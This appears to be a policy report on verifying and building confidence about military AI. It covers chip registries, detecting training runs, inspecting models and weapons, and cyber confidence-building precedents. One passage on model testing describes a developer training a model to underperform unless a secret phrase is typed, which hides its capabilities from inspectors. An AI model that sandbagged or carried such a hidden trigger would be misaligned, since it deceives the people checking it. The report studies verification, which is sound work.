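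### How well the theory fits past weapons

Vaynman and Volpe tested their two variables, distinguishability and integration, on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. They counted some technologies twice because those had changed so much over time, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both variables, then examined whether states had agreed on limits and how states checked those limits.

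| | Military use is easy to tell apart | Military use is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects. Long-range rockets after 1970: limits with several kinds of verification | Modest prospects. Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects. Warships and aircraft: limits checked by spying or by restricted inspections | "Dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones after 2006, space systems after 1970: no limits agreed |

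Their theory predicts the worst results where a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Five cases met that description, and only one, biological weapons, produced an agreement, which had no verification system. They rate 23 of the 29 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neither supporting nor contradicting it.

The space case is the most persuasive, because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. In 1967 the two powers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s satellites and space stations had many uses, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the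 Americans could not find a way to prove it harmless. A 1984 report by the Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a full ban and that inspections would disclose too much, which are the two reasons the theory gives. The two governments agreed to limit missiles in the same period, so hostility alone does not explain the failure.

The rest of the evidence needs more caution. Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. They count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although their results list no negotiations over them and states may not have wanted any limits. The theory also deliberately leaves out politics. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic upheaval can make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*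 adds that rivals must be willing to make a deal before verification problems matter.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe excluded anything that only improves other weapons, such as electricity. They point out that states had little to gain from limiting such technologies in the first place. Most would have landed in the dead zone without an agreement, so including them would have looked like further support for the theory. The exclusion is fair, but it means the data cannot show how AI will fare.

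They still predict that military AI will be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, even though a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

CBMs are still possible for technologies in the dead zone. The declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention and the 2013 measures for outer space have not worked especially well, but they show that states can use notices, contacts and declarations even when a technology makes arms control unworkable.

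### Spillover

States worry about accidents with a rival's AI as well as attacks. If a neighbour's patrol drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship and fires, both countries could be drawn into a fight, so each has some interest in the other's drones working properly. The obvious way for one to help the other is to share what it knows about testing and safety. CNAS warned in 2021 that such help could give the neighbour better weapons as well as fewer accidents.

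Whether that is a good trade depends on what the system does. If the rival uses AI to detect incoming missiles, its errors could start a nuclear war, and most governments would probably want it to work as well as possible. If the rival uses AI to guide attack drones, better testing would prevent some accidents in peacetime but lead to more deaths in wartime. CNAS leaves this choice open and says states would have to weigh the two dangers carefully.

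Breadth makes the consequences of spillover wider and harder to predict. Spillover can happen without breadth, as when advice on how to test a torpedo makes for a better torpedo, which has only one use. CNAS attributes the risk in joint civilian research on AI safety to the general-purpose character of AI knowledge. A method that stops a medical model from failing on unfamiliar images may also help a targeting model work in fog, and the scientists who share it may not know which weapons it will improve.

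CNAS compares such research to the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit as a gesture of cooperation. Within a decade, the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union could use docking manoeuvres as cover for destroying American spacecraft. The comparison is awkward because peaceful skills in space also had a military use, whether or not the mission caused that danger.

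### Many owners

During the Cold War, governments ran CBMs and owned nearly everything the measures covered. Today private companies develop most of the leading AI models. Militaries and defence ministries used to design CBMs, but Shoker and colleagues concluded that companies, academics and civil society would have to help design them for AI.

If an army rents a language model to summarise intelligence reports, the defence ministry can declare the contract but may not know what data the company used to train the model or what changed in the latest version. Romansky points out that private leadership in AI makes it harder for a rival to judge how advanced a state is, since a company's best model may or may not be available to its government. Militaries may also buy systems that were not designed for military use, particularly in areas such as border control, where civilian and military work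 overlap.

Private ownership sometimes helps, however. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are safer at sites that belong to civilian firms with no role in security, because there are fewer military secrets nearby. By that reasoning, a purely commercial data centre should be easier to open to inspectors than a military one. The advantage disappears once the firm also hosts intelligence or weapons work, and a government that wants AI throughout its forces has strong reason to hire commercial firms for that work.

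Companies also have trade secrets, but other industries have accepted inspections. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany still accepted inspections, partly because they would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections before states concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but the convention still has intrusive verification. Having many owners makes an agreement slower and more complicated, but governments can usually require the owners to cooperate, as they do with nuclear operators.

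### What breadth is not responsible for

People often blame breadth for problems that come from three other traits of AI: observers cannot see software from outside, developers can change it with an update, and people struggle to explain why a model behaves as it does.

A rival would find even a narrow AI weapon hard to trust, for reasons unrelated to breadth. For example, a torpedo's only AI might be a model that recognises the sound of one class of submarine. The model has no civilian use and only one military use. But nobody can see it from another ship, and the navy can replace it overnight in port, which would make a declaration from the day before out of date. Its engineers may also be unable to explain why it classified a particular sound as a submarine.

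States have been able to limit some widely used technologies because observers could recognise the military versions. Aircraft and ships, for example, are about as widely used as any technology in Vaynman and Volpe's data, and states have agreed limits on both.

Researchers do not always separate these traits. Vaynman and Volpe say military AI will be hard to distinguish because any signs of its purpose will be buried in opaque source code. That is a point about software, and it would apply equally to the torpedo. The effect of breadth is the uncertainty that would remain even if inspectors could read and understand everything inside a system. They would know what the torpedo's model was for, but they still could not be sure about a general model that reads maps and plans deliveries, because the same model, unaltered, could plan an artillery barrage.

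Romansky separates the two more clearly, treating dual use as one source of uncertainty and the "black box" character of AI as another. She notes that a system could still surprise people even if its developers had been open about its purpose. CNAS likewise treats being unable to see a drone's programming as a verification problem in its own right, and notes that other states can at least see how the drone behaves.

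In practice, breadth makes the other traits worse. A tester could play the torpedo's model most of the sounds it is likely to encounter, but Shoker and colleagues explain that the largest general models have so many possible behaviours that human testers can try only some of them. Frequent updates also matter more when one update can change hundreds of functions. Breadth is still worth distinguishing from the other traits, because a measure confined to one narrow use might avoid the problem of breadth but would leave the code invisible.

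### Dividing AI into narrow uses

If AI is too broad for a single measure, states could write separate measures for separate uses. CNAS took this approach in 2021, proposing some measures for military AI in general and others for particular missions, such as nuclear operations. In a roughly similar way, states have negotiated over many machines that run on electricity but not over electricity itself.

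Chemical weapons are the best precedent. The chemical industry reaches into most of the economy, and many of its products and processes could serve a weapons programme. States dealt with this in steps. The 1925 Geneva Protocol covered only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which other states could observe. Vaynman and Volpe find that states often narrow an agreement in this way when a technology has few military uses but those uses are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went much further, adding inspections of industry.

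The precedent fits AI only in part, because chemical weapons work was specialised even within armies. An inspector looking for nerve gas did not need to see an army's radar or its supply system. If Vaynman and Volpe are right that AI will spread through armed forces as widely as through the economy, an inspector looking for one military use of AI will often see several others.

Dividing AI into narrower categories would help most with the lack of a unit. Two navies could define an uncrewed boat above a certain length that can steer itself, even if they cannot define "AI system". They would have to argue about what counts as steering itself, but treaty drafters regularly settle such questions. Dividing AI this way would also ease the problem of many owners, since a navy owns and commands its boats even when a company wrote the software.

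The effect of narrowing a measure to one use of AI on distinguishability depends on whether that use has its own hardware. A neighbouring state can see and photograph an uncrewed boat. Software that recommends targets is just as narrow a use, but it can run on an ordinary laptop that the neighbour cannot tell from any other. A measure on such software would be clearly defined but no easier to check than a measure on AI in general.

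Integration mostly remains a problem under a narrow rule, because the surrounding system is still secret. Two states could agree to a very narrow rule, such as that no AI system may order a nuclear launch. To check compliance, each would have to examine the other's nuclear command system, which neither would allow. They could still announce the rule to each other and discuss it, which would be a modest CBM.

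The risk of spillover also remains. Romansky observes that even AI built inside a defence ministry would rely on the same techniques as civilian AI. Two navies might share only their methods for testing collision avoidance between uncrewed boats. This would make both safer at sea, but engineers who learn to make collision avoidance reliable also learn much of what they need to steer a boat into a ship.

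## What can be verified about AI, and what cannot?

A guided bomb with sophisticated software can look exactly like one without it. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth raised this problem in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and suggested four ways to address it. States could accept intrusive inspections, limit physical features that outsiders can see, regulate how AI systems behave, or restrict the chips that AI runs on. They were tentative about chips, because it was not clear that outsiders could observe or track large amounts of computing power.

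Much of the later research has focused on chips. It mostly concerns binding limits, which demand more evidence than a typical CBM, but the same methods could support a voluntary declaration. For example, rivals would be more likely to believe a state's announcement of where its large data centres are if they could check it. The evidence to check a declaration against is strongest for chips and data centres, weaker for the training of a large model, weaker still for the properties of the finished model, and weakest for its military use.

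### Chips and data centres

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for starting with compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can stop a buyer from getting advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations that chips perform. None of this is true of data, algorithms or finished models, which are only files.

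Few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could therefore record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is technically feasible today, and seven of the eight proposals they compare include a registry of chip locations.

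Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but the data centres it identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

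Satellites can help identify data centres, whose cooling equipment distinguishes them from warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to search. Power readings also help, but Ansari points out that they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

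Inspectors could also check chips at the sites that a state declares. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests ways for the United States to check chips it has sold abroad. An auditor could inspect a data centre by video, or direct someone with a camera through the building. The seller could also ask the owner, at random and at short notice, to return a chip. An owner who had secretly resold the chip could not return it. Inspectors under New START similarly chose which missile to inspect. The paper rates video inspection as relatively established and return requests as novel, and suggests that export controls would be a useful trial for wider agreements.

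A state could evade these checks by dividing its chips among small sites or by using hardware the registry leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) warns that the most powerful of these cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

### Large training runs

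The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times as many, 10^26, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The number of chips it needs is:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about a kilowatt per chip, the chips would draw 29 megawatts, nearly three times what a satellite search needs to detect a site. If the chips were all in one place, a rival would very likely find it.

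By the same formula, a state could avoid detection by spreading the run over a year, which would take only about 7,900 chips drawing about 8 megawatts. With a training method ten times as efficient, it could finish in 100 days with 2,900 chips. Some earlier models would have been far below the limit anyway. By Ansari's figures, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

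Finding the site also leaves open what the chips are doing. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers to report their own training figures or to cooperate voluntarily, and none had an independent technical means of checking the figures. An international agreement would need one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into four questions:

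- Did the declared chips produce the declared models and outputs?
- Do those models pass the agreed tests?
- Do the declarations account for all the computing at known data centres?
- Does the state have other data centres that it has hidden?

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these four questions inspectors were worst at answering, so strong checks on three would not make up for a weak check on the fourth.

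To check a declared training run, inspectors could pick parts of it, repeat them on computers they trust, and see whether they get the same result. This would expose a crude forgery, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to fool the test.

For the third question, sensors on the power supply could estimate how much work the chips did in total. In an invented example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that are all busy for 100 days, which makes one million chip-days. If the declared runs add up to 850,000 chip-days, the operator has to explain the other 150,000, which is about 5 per cent of what the 10^26 run would need. The method is similar to the stocktake of nuclear material and, like it, can miss violations that are smaller than the measurement error.

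Inspectors could also attach devices that record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors would have one connection to watch instead of thousands. Other researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the data centre's operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise the work.

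### Checking without seeing the secrets

Inspectors who could read everything on a rival's chips could also copy its models, so states would probably refuse such access. Engineers hope to avoid this problem with privacy-preserving computation, in which approved code runs on private data and the other side sees only the result.

A commercial version, known as confidential computing, is already built into some of Nvidia's recent chips. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models but doubts it would survive a determined attack by the United States or China, because its designers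 did not have such attackers in mind.

For state secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a more elaborate procedure:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for the data that its chips handle. This is a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it.
2. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and guard together.
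3. Computers there compare the data with the commitments. If the operator has changed anything, they will not match.
4. The inspecting state's tests run on the data, and only the results leave the building.

The tests also stay secret, so that the operator cannot prepare a model just to pass them. If all this worked, an inspection would reveal little except whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman found that some deal is always possible in that case. But nobody has built a neutral data centre of this kind, and Harack and colleagues are not yet sure that anyone can.

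Recording equipment would probably be easier to build outside AI chips than inside them. A new feature inside a chip would probably need the help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. A rival would also want proof that the feature had no hidden purpose, but inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Equipment outside the chip can be much simpler, and two states could make it together in an older factory.

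### Whistleblowers and interviews

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of checks, any one of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance. Three rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A large training run needs many engineers, any of whom might report a violation. States could start whistleblower programmes without new technology.

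It is hard to predict how well this would work. It depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government can choose loyal people for a secret project and punish anyone who talks. Harack and colleagues would combine such evidence with technical checks rather than base an agreement on it alone.

The methods differ greatly in how soon states could use them:

| Method | State of development | Time still needed |
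|---|---|---|
| Satellite search for large sites | In use; reliable above about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) | None |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | In use, but limited to each company's own customers (Ansari) | None |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Have precedents; effect uncertain (Baker and colleagues) | Little |
| Recording devices outside the chip | To be built | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
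| Checks on a few key data centres | To be built | About a year in a crash programme (Harack and colleagues) |
| Stronger checks covering more compute | To be built | One to three years of intense effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| New meters inside the chip | No working prototype (Ansari) | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread (an estimate Ansari cites) |

Harack and colleagues' estimates, made in July 2025, count from whenever governments start a serious effort. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the mechanisms that a treaty would most need as the least mature. The survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed two tasks for later researchers: testing how adversaries would get around the checks, and developing tamper-proof hardware. A year later, Baker and colleagues listed both as open problems. Researchers have produced more detailed designs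 since 2024, but most of the equipment does not exist.

### Are chips like fissile material?

Training AI takes computing hardware that states can check, while cyber weapons need no comparable hardware. Harack and colleagues note that states can develop and stockpile cyber weapons in secret, which makes robust agreements about creating them infeasible. A small team can write malicious software on ordinary computers, but nobody can yet train a leading AI model that way.

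Researchers have compared AI chips with uranium and plutonium. Chips and fissile material both come from a small number of complex industrial plants, inspectors can count or weigh them, and a state needs a lot of either to do something dangerous. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools offers for AI.

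The breadth of AI makes a registry of chips more useful for verification. The same chips train medical, commercial and military models, so one registry covers all three. States would only have to agree on which chips to count, which is much easier than defining "military AI".

But the comparison between uranium and AI chips fails in several ways. Inspectors can test uranium to learn how far a plant has enriched it, but they can't examine a chip to learn which models it has trained. For that, they need records made during the training.

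Better algorithms also steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as they are now. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how far the number of chips needed could fall before each kind of check stopped working. They concluded that monitoring known sites and tracking new chips would remain fairly effective, while searches for hidden sites would fail first.

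Accounting for chips would need to be very precise. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example are about one in 700 of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted. If a registry lost track of that many and one government had them all, that government would have enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

That government would not have to put them in one building. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. They think their system could still work, but it would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

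Openly released models are a more basic problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, a foreign army can download the model instead of doing a large training run of its own. Nuclear inspectors have never had this problem, because plutonium can't be copied. Adapting a model to a military task, known as fine-tuning, takes relatively little compute, and Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely.

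Finally, chip-making may not stay so concentrated. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. He warns that other countries could be making advanced chips by then, and that governments would have missed the period when such controls were practical.

### The properties of a finished model

A state might let a rival test a model before the state uses it. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, which summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists a model's capabilities and the quality of its safety testing among the things verification should cover. But tests show only how a model behaved during testing.

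A developer could train a model to perform badly unless the user types a secret phrase. Inspectors who did not know the phrase might wrongly conclude that the model could not design a weapon. They can sometimes uncover hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model. But Harack and colleagues point out that engineers are trying to prevent misuse by making models that nobody can fine-tune, which would also stop inspectors from using this method.

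The alternative is to examine the model itself through interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's parts do. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, judge that these methods are not mature enough to give conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. A rival government would presumably be harder to convince than those experts.

This is one reason many proposals limit training compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's case that its model is safe. They use compute as a proxy because the science of AI safety is underdeveloped. Inspectors may one day be able to confirm that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but they could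 not determine from that whether it was safe.

Inspectors have better prospects of proving which model a data centre is running, because they can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the model they tested. They could also check how people use it. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the operator commits to a record of every exchange with the model, and the inspectors then choose a random sample to examine. The chance of catching at least one violation is:

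chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of exchanges that break the rules)^(number examined)

If one exchange in a hundred breaks the rules, inspectors who sample 300 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one in a million does, they would need to sample about three million for the same chance. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal routine military use of a civilian service, but it would probably miss a single request for help with a weapon.

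Reading the exchanges might not reveal what a model is being used for either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan prompts and outputs for forbidden research, and warns that users could disguise their work to get past it. Because of the model's breadth, even an undisguised request can be ambiguous. Harack and colleagues give the example of a request to find weaknesses in a computer system, which may be worded identically whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

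### The military use of a model

The training run in the earlier example needed 29,000 chips, but a finished targeting model may need only a few, inside a vehicle. Four chips that each use as much power as an H100 would draw about 4 kilowatts, or 1/2,500 of the load a satellite search needs to detect a site. Baker and colleagues describe methods for cases where thousands of chips work for months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

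Inspectors would have to examine the weapon itself. Harack and colleagues consider several things they might try to establish:

- **The AI cannot fire the weapon.** Inspectors could study the hardware to confirm that the software has no access to the trigger. They would learn a great deal about the weapon, and its owner could later arrange for a distant computer to send the order to fire.
- **The computer on board is too weak for full autonomy.** This is easier to establish, but it reveals design details that an enemy could use, and more efficient models might make the judgement out of date.
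- **The weapon contains an approved model.** Inspectors would test a model, watch engineers install it, and check its fingerprint later. The hardware for doing this securely is speculative and, on an optimistic view, several years away.
- **The weapon obeyed the rules in use.** It could keep a protected log for examination later, perhaps after a war. This needs no speculative technology, but human reviewers would see military secrets, and engineers do not know how to turn the laws of war into an automatic test.

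Software updates can invalidate any check made before a weapon goes into use. Scharre and Lamberth observed in 2022 that a state can change its software as soon as inspectors leave, and can do so across a whole force far faster than it could build new missiles. They considered devices that would report any change, but noted that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could then look like a violation. Harack and colleagues discuss hardware that would permanently accept only one model, but an army that updates its software often would be reluctant to adopt it.

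Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting visible features, which would not require inspecting software. States worried about swarms of small armed drones that choose their own targets could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But states would have to give up many weapons that they do not object to, and small armed drones are useful.

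Later work has developed Scharre and Lamberth's tentative 2022 idea about chips into a set of engineering plans, but inspecting weapons looks about as difficult as it did then. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same five years.

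Verification works best for the most general parts of AI, the chips and data centres that could serve any purpose, and worst for the military use that rivals fear most. A government could have a fair idea of how much compute its rival owns and still not know whether the rival's missiles choose their own targets. AI's breadth is only part of the reason, since a model that could only recognise tanks would be just as easy to hide in a vehicle.

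Declarations about large data centres are more useful as CBMs than declarations about AI in weapons, because they are easier to check. Other states can already check some data-centre declarations with satellites, and could check more if governments paid for the equipment. If a state declared that none of its drones selected targets without a person's approval, its rivals would have to trust the declaration or judge from how the drones behaved.

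## What did cyber confidence-building achieve, and which lessons carry over to AI?

Cyber weapons are the closest precedent for military AI. Attackers and defenders use much of the same software, on the same networks as banks and hospitals. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their "dead zone", where states have agreed on no limits, but states have agreed on many CBMs for cyberspace. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has sixteen, the Organization of American States eleven, the United Nations eight and the West African bloc ECOWAS three. If breadth made CBMs unworkable, we would expect these measures to have failed.

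States adopted cyber confidence-building measures without any dedicated means of verification. In *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study for the think tank interface, Pleil (2025) explains why inspectors would struggle. States have never agreed what counts as a cyberweapon. A program that finds weak points in a network is useful to a criminal, to a company testing its own defences and to an intelligence service. Some attackers use no malicious software and instead log in through an ordinary remote-access service and use the administrative tools already on the machine, so an inspector looking for a weapon would find only ordinary software.

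Military budgets don't help much either, because the same spending can pay for both attack and defence. Pleil thinks outsiders might still spot trends by combining budgets with evidence of whom a government recruits and which companies it hires.

### The United Nations talks

Russia introduced the first UN resolution on the subject in 1998. For the next two decades the UN worked mainly through Groups of Governmental Experts, panels of 15 to 25 national experts who issue a report only if all of them agree. Hitchens and Gallagher (2018), in *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere*, describe the first five groups, and Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, continues the history to 2025:

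- **2004–05:** no agreement, because the experts disagreed about military uses of information technology.
- **2009–10:** agreement that states needed dialogue, CBMs and help for countries with less expertise.
- **2012–13:** agreement that international law applies in cyberspace, with a list of CBMs that included national points of contact.
- **2014–15:** recommended rules of state behaviour, and a proposal for a directory of contacts.
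- **2016–17:** no agreement, because the experts could not settle how the law of self-defence and the law of war apply.
- **2019–21:** more detail on what the contacts should do.

Questions about the use of force defeated both of the groups that failed. The other four all included CBMs in their reports.

The UN also set up working groups open to every member state. The second of these met from 2021 to July 2025 and agreed eight voluntary CBMs, four in 2023 and four in 2024. States should:

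1. nominate a point of contact and use the global directory;
2. hold consultations with one another;
3. share documents such as national strategies and laws;
4. develop and practise CBMs together;
5. exchange information on building up expertise;
6. run seminars and training;
7. exchange advice on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids;
8. work with private companies.

Most of these are so general that nearly any government could claim to be doing them already. Only the first, putting a name on a list, would be easy for another state to check.

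States turned down the more demanding proposals, which included greater openness about their cyber capabilities, mandatory forms for messages, and a council to decide who was behind an attack. Dominioni concludes that states avoided anything they considered intrusive, and that once they had a list of measures they preferred to put it into practice before adding to it.

The working group passed its unfinished work to a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. The new body inherited the directory and must hold regular tests and exercises. It also has to decide whether states should use a standard form when they contact one another, which the working group had left open.

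### How the directory of contacts works

The experts first mentioned national contacts for cyber crises in 2013. States agreed to create a global directory of these contacts in 2022, and the UN launched it on 9 May 2024. By then 92 states, a little under half of the UN's members, had nominated a contact.

Suppose a hospital's computers fail, and the country's computer emergency response team traces the attack to servers abroad. These teams, often called CERTs, are the engineers who investigate and contain attacks. A query could then travel as follows:

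1. The country's point of contact looks up the counterpart in the state where the servers are.
2. The contact writes to that office directly, describes the evidence, and asks who controls the servers or whether someone can shut them down.
3. The foreign office passes the question to whichever of its own agencies can investigate.
4. It replies, if it chooses to. It might report that criminals rented the servers, or that a third state had broken into them to disguise where the attack came from.

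The UN's disarmament office keeps the directory but does not judge who is right. Some governments objected to any use of the directory for political assessments of other states' actions.

The disarmament office ran its first "ping" test in June 2024, emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. In March 2025 it ran a fuller simulation with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. A ping test shows whether anybody reads the inbox, but not whether a government would answer honestly about an attack it had ordered. A 24-hour deadline is also slow compared with malicious software, which can reach computers around the world in seconds.

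The tests had little support at first. When some states raised them early in the talks, others worried about sovereignty and misuse of the directory. The tests were much easier to accept two years later, after everyone had agreed to have a directory and they had become a way to keep it working. Dominioni thinks the talks made progress by settling on one feasible measure and adding the details afterwards.

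### Sixteen measures in Europe

The OSCE's 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. They adopted eleven cyber CBMs in 2013 and five more in 2016.

Under the 2013 measures, states exchange information about threats and about their own policies and organisations. They also nominate points of contact and consult one another when an incident causes tension, and their experts meet at least three times a year. The 2016 measures cover workshops, protected communication channels, partnerships with companies, critical infrastructure, and reporting software vulnerabilities.

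The OSCE's wording is firmer than the UN's. In 2013 the UN experts wrote that states "should consider" exchanging information on contacts. That year the OSCE's members agreed that they "will nominate" a contact and update the details annually. Both commitments are voluntary, but it is easier to notice when a state has not met the OSCE one.

In 2017 the members decided to stop adding measures for the time being and work on the ones they had. Progress had been slow. In 2018 Hitchens and Gallagher blamed this on vague language, worries about national security and privacy, and the complicated relations between governments and the companies that run most of the internet. From 2018, individual states could "adopt" a measure and work out how it should operate.

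Germany and Switzerland adopted the third measure, on consultations. It is meant for a state that has suffered a serious attack and suspects another member, but has limited evidence. The state can ask for an explanation privately, without accusing anyone in public or revealing how it detected the attack. The two countries drew up a procedure for such requests, which OSCE members practised in 2024 and 2025. The second exercise used the real contacts, the OSCE's communication network and its message templates. By December 2025 no state had used the procedure in a real case.

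### What Pleil's study found

Pleil examined how far states had carried out their cyber CBMs in six organisations: the OSCE, the UN, ECOWAS, the Organization of American States, the ASEAN Regional Forum (a security forum for the Asia-Pacific), and the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia.

She read documents, interviewed experts and looked for evidence of what states had actually done. She then sorted the measures into four categories: not implemented, implemented but not widely, widely implemented, and not enough information to tell.

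One difficulty was deciding what to credit to a CBM. A government that names a contact for the OSCE's directory is plainly carrying out the measure. Writing a national cybersecurity strategy may also help to reassure its neighbours, but it would probably have done that anyway. Pleil recorded the two kinds of activity separately to avoid exaggerating what the CBMs had achieved.

She finds that, in general, states agree on measures more easily than they carry them out. Measures that require something specific, such as a named contact, are the easiest to follow. Many others depend on expertise that some governments lack, so much of the activity consists of training. The ASEAN Regional Forum carries out its measures mainly through workshops. ECOWAS adopted its measures only in 2024 and had yet to put them into practice.

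The results for individual OSCE measures are uneven. Pleil rates the exchange of views on threats as implemented but not widely, partly because only some states regularly use the network for it. She did not find enough information to judge cooperation between national agencies. Based on the two exercises, she rates the consultation procedure as widely implemented.

That last rating shows the limits of a scale that measures activity, since a state could take part in every exercise and still ignore a query during a crisis. Pleil argues that success should not be judged by visible products alone, since regular contact may itself build trust. This is plausible, especially for officials who would otherwise never meet, but very hard to test.

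### Two agreements between rivals

Agreements between two governments are harder to study because the details are usually confidential, but there is some public evidence of what happened after two of them.

In 2013 the United States and Russia set up three communication links for cyber incidents. One connected their computer emergency response teams. Another used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had created in the 1980s to exchange notices about missiles. The third was a telephone line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Pleil writes that these arrangements lasted until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, but the nuclear centres stayed open.

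On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the nuclear centres to warn Moscow about interference in the vote. American officials told reporters that the reply was noncommittal. In December, Obama said the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process after he confronted Putin in person in September, though until just before election day WikiLeaks was still publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen. The channel carried the message as intended, but there is no proof that the message changed anything, since Russia may already have done most of what it planned.

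In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the American nor the Chinese government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. They also promised to respond promptly to requests for information and help in dealing with malicious cyber activity. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments, so both countries could continue it.

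*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, found that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen steeply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. Other causes of the fall included Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The agreement may have reinforced a decline that had already begun, but it did not secure lasting restraint.

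| Measure | Adoption | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
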